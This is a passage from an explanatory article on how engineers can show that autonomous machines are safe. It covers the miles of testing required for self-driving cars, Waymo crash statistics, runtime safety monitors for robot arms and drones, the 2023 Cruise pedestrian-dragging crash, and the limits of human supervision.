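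The test has to be longer where existing traffic is safer. Gottschalk and colleagues give 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres for all German roads in 2019 and 1.1 for motorways. The formula therefore requires about 750 million kilometres without a death on all roads and 2.7 billion on motorways. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an estimate by Wachenfeld and Winner of 6.6 billion kilometres for a motorway system.

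Even these are minimum distances, because they assume that nothing goes wrong during the test. A car exactly as safe as the average American driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs and 578 million if two do. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that the rate is below a limit. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

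*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates of billions of miles on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, because they derived it from the binomial distribution.

Another objection is that RAND assumed too small a fleet. RAND calculated that 100 cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this calculation "just silly" and points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. The RAND commentary had already noted that 10,000 cars running day and night could cover 275 million miles in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would already be in public use.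 If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die during the 275 million miles of testing.

### Why aircraft software does not depend on this test

Programmed software cannot pass a test of this kind either when the target is strict enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. The two NASA researchers calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure:

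| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such an expensive system. Observing a single failure also gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Ten copies would have to run without failure for about 342,000 years to give 95% confidence that the rate is low enough.

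Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could save time by observing how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. For aircraft software that handles ten inputs a second, that chance would need to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but testing would take about 340,000 years to reveal the last one.

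Software that acts rarely is much easier to test. If a function receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of 16 days for the same ten-hour target. A robot that updates its plan ten times a second doesn't have this advantage, because tests of that length would run no faster than the robot operates.

Airlines nevertheless fly with computers in control, because engineers justify their safety mainly by analysing the design, not by accumulating test hours. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that the aviation standard DO-178C does not let engineers infer a failure rate from the level of rigour they applied. IEC 61508, the general standard, allows more use of statistics. An annex gives the failure-free running time that would qualify existing software at 95%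 confidence, from 3 million hours (342 years for a single controller) at the lowest integrity level to 3 billion hours at the highest.

A fenced robot therefore does not need three million uneventful cycles to be trusted, because engineers can check its fence and gate switch directly. They have no comparable check for a trained network that has to find forearms. Where direct checks provide little evidence, the safety claim has to rest more on testing, and the amount of testing required is as large as it was for Butler and Finelli.

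Design analysis does not prove a rate of 10⁻⁹ either. Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem in 1993, using commercial aviation as an example. In the message Jones replied to, Strigini recalls their finding that flying before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence engineers already had in so low a rate. They also argued that the engineers' other evidence did not make claims of such a rate plausible.

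### When past miles stop counting

Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical claims about software. They argue that a program does not corrode or wear out, and that if it fails in certain circumstances, it will fail every time those circumstances recur. Other researchers, including Littlewood, reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so failures still appear random to an observer. This reply is convincing for a machine in an open environment, where chance determines who walks past and in what light. But the formula is then only as reliable as the assumption that future conditions will resemble those in the test.

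The formula assumes that the machine stays the same. According to Daniels and Tudor, engineers must start counting again after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the earlier data. Ten thousand hours without a failure is also better evidence than ten thousand hours with ten failures that programmers then fixed, even though neither program has a known fault at the end. This is a problem for learned components, because developers improve them by retraining them on their failures. A factory with 20 arms, each making 500 handovers a day, would log about 300,000 handovers a month, so if it retrained the detector every month, no version would reach three million.

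A program can start to behave differently the longer it runs, even if its code doesn't change. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that counts its own uses with a 16-bit number. It works 65,535 times, then the counter returns to zero and the next use fails. Running a million copies for an hour each therefore does not show that one copy will run for a day. Testing the fleet of 100 arms for two months has the same weakness, because it cannot reveal a fault that takes a year to develop.

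The surroundings have to stay the same too, and the test has to represent them. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on its first leap day. For the robot arm, the change might be a new box of blue gloves or low winter sun. Workers may also change how they behave around the arm. Someone who watched it warily in its first week may reach across it without looking by its tenth, because it has never hit her.

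Betschinske and colleagues explain that the usual model requires accidents to occur independently of one another, as well as at a constant rate. A fleet shares its software, so a bad update can cause the same mistake in every car on the same day. Cars driven in the same weather also don't provide independent tests, and driving on a sunny afternoon doesn't show how the software handles snow, however many cars are used.

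Finally, tests can only count failures that someone or something detects. If a robot arm's camera misses a worker's forearm, the software has no way to record the miss, and if she pulls back in time, the log shows a normal handover. A second camera or a human reviewer could catch such cases, but the engineers would then have to find out how many the second check misses. Human driving records are incomplete too. The US road safety agency estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are not reported to the police, so a comparison with police records can make human drivers look safer than they are.

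### Getting by with less testing

Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the distance that test vehicles must drive. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work was funded by the car supplier Continental, reviewed these methods for driver assistance and automated driving. They found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. How much a method reduces the distance depends on what engineers are willing to assume.

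The factory could count near misses, which are far more common than accidents, by recording the smallest distance between the screwdriver and the worker in each handover. Suppose the distance falls below 30 centimetres once in 1,000 handovers, below 20 once in 10,000 and below 10 once in 100,000. Extending this pattern to zero suggests one contact in a million handovers, and the factory can make that estimate from a few hundred thousand.

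Using near misses to estimate the risk of contact works if a contact is just an extreme version of a close pass. That assumption may be reasonable for errors in braking or measuring distance, which vary by degrees. It fails for a robot arm that cannot detect blue gloves. The arm keeps its distance from every hand it detects and makes no attempt to avoid the others. Its passes do not get gradually closer as more blue gloves appear, so data on ordinary near misses would not reveal the fault.

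Developers can also skip the uneventful part of driving. Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, described a method that keeps only the potentially dangerous situations, and claimed that 1,000 test miles could replace 300,000 to 100 million miles on the road. To convert the result back into an accident rate, engineers must know how often each situation occurs. They must also choose the right situations, because the test cannot detect crashes in those it leaves out. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make that choice reliably, because cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in situations that a person would not consider critical.

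#### Starting from what engineers already believe

The 3 / *p* formula leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference starts with their existing confidence in the system and updates it as evidence arrives. Strigini considers this more realistic than RAND's calculation, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives.

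The conservative version asks engineers for only a limited statement of belief and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest. For example, they might be 90% confident that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. The calculation treats the car as exactly that safe if they are right, and as just worse than a human driver if they are wrong. An unsafe car of this kind is the most likely to survive the test undetected. If θ is the initial confidence and *q* the human death rate, the confidence after *n* miles without a death is at least

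θe^(−*qn*/10) / [θe^(−*qn*/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−*qn*)].

With RAND's death rate, reaching 95% requires these distances:

| Initial confidence that the car is at least ten times safer than a human driver | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Engineers who start out 90% confident that the system is safe need little more than a quarter of RAND's distance, while those who start at 50% need slightly more than RAND's. Strigini similarly says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. That initial confidence has to come from design analysis, component tests and simulation, all of which provide weaker evidence when the system is autonomous. A manufacturer that claims 90% without this evidence cuts about 200 million miles of testing without justification.

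#### Two chances to detect the same hand

Redundancy appears to reduce the testing much further. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each look for the worker's forearm, and either can stop the arm. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the forearm is the product of their separate chances of missing it. For the pair to miss no more than one forearm in a million handovers, each sensor may miss one in a thousand. Testing each sensor to that level takes about 3,700 handovers without a miss, allowing for the extra confidence that two tests require. The total is about 7,400 handovers instead of three million, a reduction by a factor of about 400. For a stricter target in road traffic, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate a factor of about 28,700.

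The errors must be independent, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that neural networks tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers trained networks to classify small images, such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the networks always fail together.

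For two detectors that each miss a share *p* of forearms, with a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the same one is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is one in a thousand and ρ is 0.6, both detectors miss about one forearm in 1,700. The second detector catches only 40% of the forearms the first one misses, and the pair fails 600 times as often as it would if the detectors failed independently. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make the failure rate about 11 times higher than under independence. Engineers would need a great deal of data to rule out a correlation that small, because joint failures are rare and they had hoped to avoid waiting for them.

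Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation by giving networks different views of a three-dimensional object, as different sensors might, but still fell short of the theoretical saving. Training networks specifically to make different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made each network less accurate. They call the experiments preliminary. Engineers should not apply the figure of 0.6 to a real robot, because small pictures of characters are very different from the data produced by a camera and a laser scanner, which have different physical weaknesses, but the figure does show that they have to measure independence before claiming it.

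Hand-written programs have a similar problem. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable but failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hatton later analysed the same data and found that three programs taking a majority vote were still five to nine times as reliable as one. Redundancy is therefore worth having, even when it saves far less test time than the multiplication implies. However, two detectors that can each stop the arm will produce more false alarms than one.

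### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven almost the distance that RAND calculated in its report. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The number of Waymo crashes in this table is calculated from the published reductions in crashes.

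| Crash outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | About 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | About 3 |

The fleet had 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, a difference that chance cannot explain. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A fleet with three such crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of up to 8.8 over the same distance, which is still less than a sixth of the human figure.

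Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so in these cities, at least, the lower total does not come from shifting risk onto people on foot. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and account for nearly half of those that remain.

Waymo has an interest in the answer, so independent work matters. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed federal reports on driverless vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often don't report them. The researchers therefore judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. After removing duplicates and irrelevant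 cases, they had 736 incidents involving several companies and judged 22% of them possibly reportable.

By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, so in most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car. The 68% is compatible with Waymo's 82% because it covers an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries. The analysis is not fully independent, since Teoh and colleagues had to take the driverless mileage from Waymo. Their judgements about the reports were also subjective, and they settled disagreements among themselves. They say the method will become unsustainable as the fleets grow.

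The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from a several-month period, when the fleet had driven 96 million miles in total. In the crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel had come off. That suggests the software causes few serious crashes, although Waymo's published rates count every crash regardless of fault.

These comparisons depend on which human drivers are included. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and says that mileage data for sober, attentive drivers is not readily available. One of its studies with the insurer Swiss Re made a harder comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, so having newer vehicles does not account for much of the difference.

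The figures cover past driving on city streets with little or no snow, and they exclude motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Waymo combines the miles from many software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles per version for firm conclusions. The average is good evidence that introducing the fleet reduced injuries in these places, but weaker evidence about how safe next month's software will be, or how safe the cars would be in a city with icy roads.

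#### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are not enough to support a claim about deaths, though they are close to RAND's figure of 275 million. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies during those miles. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in the areas where it operates. RAND's death rate is also the wrong benchmark for robotaxis on city streets, because it covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorways and motorcycles.

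The units also differ. RAND counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. Police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with a human rate per crash could make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

The required mileage will soon be within reach. Quartz reports that Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles through March 2026, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would take about ten months to reach the 435 million miles that RAND's method requires after one death, and about a year and a half to reach the 578 million required after two. Mileage on this scale was unrealistic when Google had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles, but it is now realistic for a large fleet, although a valid comparison would still need the local death rate.

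Few other developers can offer this kind of evidence. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. Even less evidence is available for factory robots, because American accident counts don't include any measure of exposure. A company that makes robot arms for handing screwdrivers to workers may sell a few dozen, install each at a different bench, and change the software before any arm reaches three million handovers.

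## Can a simpler safety system limit what the machine may do?

A company that cannot test its robot arm on three million handovers can instead try to make the arm's bad decisions harmless. Its engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler function that checks the arm during operation and intervenes when it is about to cross a limit. They concentrate on proving that the monitor and whatever happens after it intervenes are safe, and leave the software that chooses the movements unproven. That software can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as nothing it does can take the arm past the limit.

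### The simplex architecture

This arrangement is older than robots that use machine learning. It grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) set out early ideas for factory computers in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) explain in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* that the aim was to let engineers change control software safely while the system was running. A new version might work better but might also contain mistakes, so a trusted version stood by to take over. The title of Sha's 2001 paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, states the principle. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the approach as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features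 of the second.

Sorting a list is one example. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is short enough for programmers to prove correct, but it may need about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. A faster, more complicated program needs perhaps tens of millions, but may contain a mistake. The computer can check that the fast program's output is in order with only 999,999 comparisons, and must also check that no item has gone missing or changed. If the output fails either check or takes too long to arrive, the computer uses bubble sort instead. The final list is correct even if the fast program makes mistakes, because its correctness depends only on the checks and bubble sort.

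Unlike a badly sorted list, which a computer can sort again, a blow from a robot arm can't be undone. The arm's monitor therefore has to step in while the fallback can still prevent the harm.

In aviation, the current standard for this approach is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. ASTM, an American standards body, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. The system works in a repeating cycle:

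1. A complex function, such as a learned autopilot, works out the next command.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by comparing separate measurements, and passes on only what the other safety parts can trust.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
4. A switch passes on the complex function's command if the aircraft is within the threshold. Otherwise it passes on the command of a simpler recovery function.
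5. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The threshold has to leave room for the recovery. Suppose a drone must never go below 30 metres and is descending at 10 metres per second. If the monitor and switch take half a second to act, the drone loses 5 metres. If the recovery function then slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second, the drone loses another 10 metres before it stops descending. The monitor must therefore step in at 45 metres or higher. If the drone goes below 30 metres, the safety system has failed, whatever the autopilot was doing.

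Only the complex function is allowed to lack the usual evidence. The other parts must reach the level of assurance the safety assessment requires, and the protection works only in conditions where both the monitor and a recovery function work. For example, detecting a ridge ahead is not enough if the ridge rises faster than the drone can climb.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who discussed the thinking behind the revised standard, came from organisations including Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their involvement does not mean approval. ASTM acknowledged that, when it wrote the document, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

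### How close the arm may come

For the arm that hands screwdrivers to a worker, the obvious limit is a distance. Engineers call the method speed and separation monitoring, and it is the subject of guidance by Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots that share a workspace. Most of its requirements are now in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, which has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. With simplified symbols, the specification's formula is

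S = H + R + B + C + Z

H is the distance a person covers while the arm reacts and stops. R is the distance the arm travels while its safety system reacts, and B is the distance it travels while braking. C is an allowance for reach, and Z is an allowance for measurement error, as in the light-curtain calculation.

Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres during it. With 0.20 metres for measurement errors, and assuming for now that the sensor detects every part of the body at once, the distance is

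0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

These figures are illustrative. They give more than the earlier 0.8 metres mainly because this arm moves twice as fast.

In this calculation, the arm heads straight for the person until it stops, which covers any path the planner might choose. A robot with a known path could pass much closer, because engineers could show that it was about to turn away. They don't know the autonomous arm's path in advance, so they have to limit its speed instead, and something other than the planner has to enforce that limit. If the brakes always slow the arm at the same rate, the required distance at a speed of *v* metres per second is 0.36 + 0.58*v* + 0.15*v*² metres.

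| Arm's speed | Time to stop | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.18 s | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.40 s | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.70 s | 2.12 m |

If the engineers believed an arm would stay below 1 metre per second but it reached 2, it would need almost twice the distance they had allowed.

Even at a speed close to zero, the formula requires 0.36 metres. For the handover, engineers need another method from the same standard, power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. A screwdriver makes this difficult. A force of 50 newtons over 50 square centimetres of a blunt gripper produces a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre, but the same force on a blade tip of 5 square millimetres produces a thousand times that pressure.

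ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a particular application as collaborative. An arm that is safe when it hands over a sponge may not be safe when it hands over a screwdriver.

### What engineers still have to prove

Engineers first have to prove that the monitor detects the person. If it uses the same camera network as the planner, both may miss a hand in a blue glove. A laser scanner that reacts to anything within a set distance does not have to recognise a hand, so engineers can test it more directly. But a scanner mounted near the floor may detect only the worker's legs while she reaches forward. The insurers' guidance allows 0.85 metres for a whole arm. Adding this raises the distance from 1.09 to 1.94 metres, and someone working at the bench would always be inside it.

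The monitor also has to act in time, whatever the planner is doing. If they share a processor, a planner processing a crowded scene could delay the monitor. A delay of 0.1 seconds lets the person travel another 0.16 metres and the arm another 0.10. The braking figures must hold for the heaviest tool and the worst arm position for braking, because the planner might choose either.

How reliable the monitor must be depends on how often the planner needs correcting. Suppose the planner sends the arm too close once in ten handovers and the monitor misses one such approach in 100,000. If these failures are independent, an unsafe approach gets through once in a million handovers. If a retrained planner sends the arm too close in every second handover, the rate rises to one in 200,000, although the monitor hasn't changed. Engineers who want to leave the planner unproven must assume that it needs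 correcting every time, so to keep the rate at one in a million, they need a monitor that misses no more than one approach in a million.

That claim is still easier to support than one about the planner. Engineers can analyse a simple monitor's design, and they can stage dangerous approaches with a dummy instead of waiting for them. At one approach every ten seconds, the 300,000 successes needed to show a miss rate below one in 100,000 would take about five weeks. The dummy's clothing, posture and direction have to vary, because otherwise the trials would cover only one kind of approach.

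Evidence about the monitor also lasts longer. ASTM lists as a benefit that developers can change the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. A factory that retrains its planner every month would have to restart its count of safe handovers each time, but it could keep its evidence about the monitor as long as the monitor stayed the same. It should still log how often the monitor intervenes.

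A monitor protects only against dangers that someone has identified and that it can measure. The arm's separation rule, for instance, does not cover which way the blade points. Some knowledge is hard to turn into a limit. A car's monitor can check its braking distance, but distance measurements can't show that the school the car is passing has just let out. The semantic gap remains for dangers the monitor does not cover.

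Some robot companies would like to replace physical fences with such software. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a "virtual cage" that grows and shrinks as people and robots move. Sharif founded 3Laws, which has a commercial interest in the idea, but he is right that the safety system must behave predictably even when the AI's perception fails. His suggestion to use several cheaper sensors instead of expensive certified ones is more doubtful, because the sensors may fail together.

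### Slower work and needless stops

If the worker bends over the bench half a metre from the arm, the arm has to slow to about 0.25 metres per second. A movement of 1.5 metres then takes 6 seconds instead of 1.5. Over 500 handovers a day, the factory loses 37.5 minutes.

The loss of efficiency is larger with a cruder monitor. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, factories typically run the robot at one constant speed, set low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace, so it is slow even when nobody is near. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* warns that lost efficiency makes companies less willing to let people and robots work together.

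The deep-learning framework uses trained networks to locate people's body parts and lets the robot move faster when people are far enough away. This could recover much of the lost time, but it puts a learned component inside the safety system. Engineers would then have to prove that the network is reliable, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

False alarms also waste time. A monitor that checks the space ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one in 100,000 wrongly reports a person, the arm stops needlessly about three times a shift. The engineers could require two detections in a row, which would remove most of these stops, but the extra tenth of a second would increase the separation distance from 1.09 to 1.35 metres. They could also make the sensor less sensitive, but it might then miss a real hand. Workers who lose patience with the stops may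 look for ways to disable the monitor.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A robot arm bolted to a bench can stop, apply its brakes and cut the power. This puts it in a safe state, a condition in which it can do no serious harm, though engineers must still check that it doesn't drop its load or trap someone's hand.

An aircraft in flight has no such state. ASTM therefore defines a safe state more broadly, as a condition within acceptable limits. One of its examples is a system that prevents collisions with the ground. The system's fallback can turn a dangerous descent into a climb, but the aircraft still needs working engines, a clear path and somewhere to land. Engineers have to show that in every condition where the monitor might use the fallback, it will bring the aircraft to a condition where it can continue safely.

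Cutting the power to a two-legged robot does not make it safe, because it needs power to stay upright. If a robot 1.7 metres tall fell like a rigid pole, starting five degrees off vertical, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. A person could walk 1.9 metres in that time, so keeping people out of reach of the fall would require about 3.6 metres of clear floor in every direction, more than three times the arm's separation distance. A real robot would bend at the knees and might fall differently.

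The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but it would have to keep its balance while doing so, perhaps with a damaged leg or someone leaning on it. The fallback would then need working motors, sensors and balancing software, which would make it nearly as complicated as the part it was supposed to replace.

Industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced do not yet have a finished safety standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, numbered 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots with legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. According to the proposal for the standard, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines, and the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around. ISO acknowledged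 that some factories were already using them. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, so the standard would be finished in 2028.

A car in traffic is a harder case, because it can stop almost anywhere but may then be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Developers often have it pull over and stop, which the industry calls reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term refers to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

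### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise says Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM. The reports did not cover safety engineering practices. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, combined their timelines to examine those practices, and the times below are from his reconstruction.

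| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.7 | The pedestrian, crossing against the signal, stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
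| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The car responds to the wheel slip by slowing down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Its collision software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car carried out the manoeuvre its designers had intended for one. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found errors about the woman's location, which part of the car hit her and the car's own position. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman therefore treats the case as evidence that engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts.

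The car had already stopped, and staying still would have spared the pedestrian the dragging. It moved again after a twentieth of a second because of what its software had concluded about the collision. The pedestrian was too close for the laser sensors to detect properly, and the software had lost track of her, so the fallback depended on the same perception of its surroundings that had just failed. Cameras recorded her legs throughout the manoeuvre, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision.

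Wheel slip, a much simpler signal, limited the harm. It showed that the car was not moving as commanded, and the car stopped without ever recognising that someone was trapped. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the law firm's report. Even so, the car came to its final stop five seconds after the wheel first spun.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote assistance centre, whose staff connected only after the manoeuvre had begun. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on. A monitor could enforce a simple rule that the car stays still after any contact until somebody has checked. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump, and it would be dangerous on a railway crossing. Cruise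 had already been in conflict with the city over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews, so it had reason to want stopped cars out of the way. But engineers can list exceptions such as railway crossings in advance, whereas the pullover required the car to interpret a collision that its sensors could barely observe.

The rule would have prevented the dragging but not the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by starting to brake as soon as she entered its lane. Instead, the car sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her a quarter of a second after that.

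### Restricting the surroundings instead

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by restricting where the machine works and who can come near it. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three safeguards for a robot that fastens collars on aircraft fuselages: a fence, fixed sensors that separate it from workers, and a safety zone that changes as the robot works. The fence requires the simplest evidence but prevents people and the robot from sharing the job. The changing zone allows the most flexible work but requires a monitor that can follow the robot wherever it goes.

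The tool-handing arm could pass screwdrivers through a hatch. It puts one in a tray and withdraws, a shutter closes behind it, and only after that a door opens on the worker's side. Engineers can use the same methods they use for a fenced robot to prove that the shutter and the door are never open at the same time, whatever the planner does. If the hatch adds 3 seconds to each handover, it adds 25 minutes a day, less than the 37.5 minutes lost when the arm slows down beside the worker. But she has to fetch the tool herself, which is awkward if she is holding a part in place. An arm that always delivers to the same tray could also follow a fixed program, so the factory might no longer need a robot that plans its own movements.

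A restriction helps only while it holds. The industrial robot standard covers workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public is kept away, so a factory cannot rely on it alone when children visit on an open day. Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument that an autonomous system stays safe outside its intended conditions, because the system may leave them unexpectedly. Engineers have to show that it detects when it is leaving those conditions, handles the transition and has a strategy for keeping the risk low outside them. For the arm, this might mean a sensor that detects an open maintenance panel and a switch that cuts the power.

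Some machines can't do their job if they are kept away from people. A railway can keep people off its tracks, but a delivery robot has to share pavements with them, and a robot that helps retirement home residents out of their chairs has to touch them.

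## Can a human supervisor make up for missing evidence?

A person may recognise a danger that a runtime monitor's engineers never thought of, so designers often keep someone watching a machine they cannot fully show to be safe. Test cars carry safety drivers, doctors review a program's advice before acting on it, and a factory could put a worker with a stop button beside the robot arm that hands out screwdrivers.

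A safety case that relies on a human supervisor needs evidence that the supervisor can intervene effectively, and having someone present does not provide that evidence. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies, in fields including nuclear power, rail and aviation, discussed inspection robots. The participants wanted evidence that operators can intervene effectively.

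### What the supervisor has to get right

The colleague at the bench prevents an injury only if he notices the danger, realizes the arm will not deal with it, has time to act, and has a working button. This table gives each step an invented probability, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| He notices that the worker's forearm and the arm are about to meet | 90% |
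| He understands that the arm is not going to avoid her | 90% |
| He has time to press the button before they meet | 80% |
| The button stops the arm | 99% |

The chance that he prevents the injury is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.64.

No single step in the supervision looks bad on its own, but the human supervisor still misses more than a third of the dangers. If the robot arm alone would injure somebody once in 100,000 handovers, his supervision reduces that to about once in 280,000, well short of one in a million.

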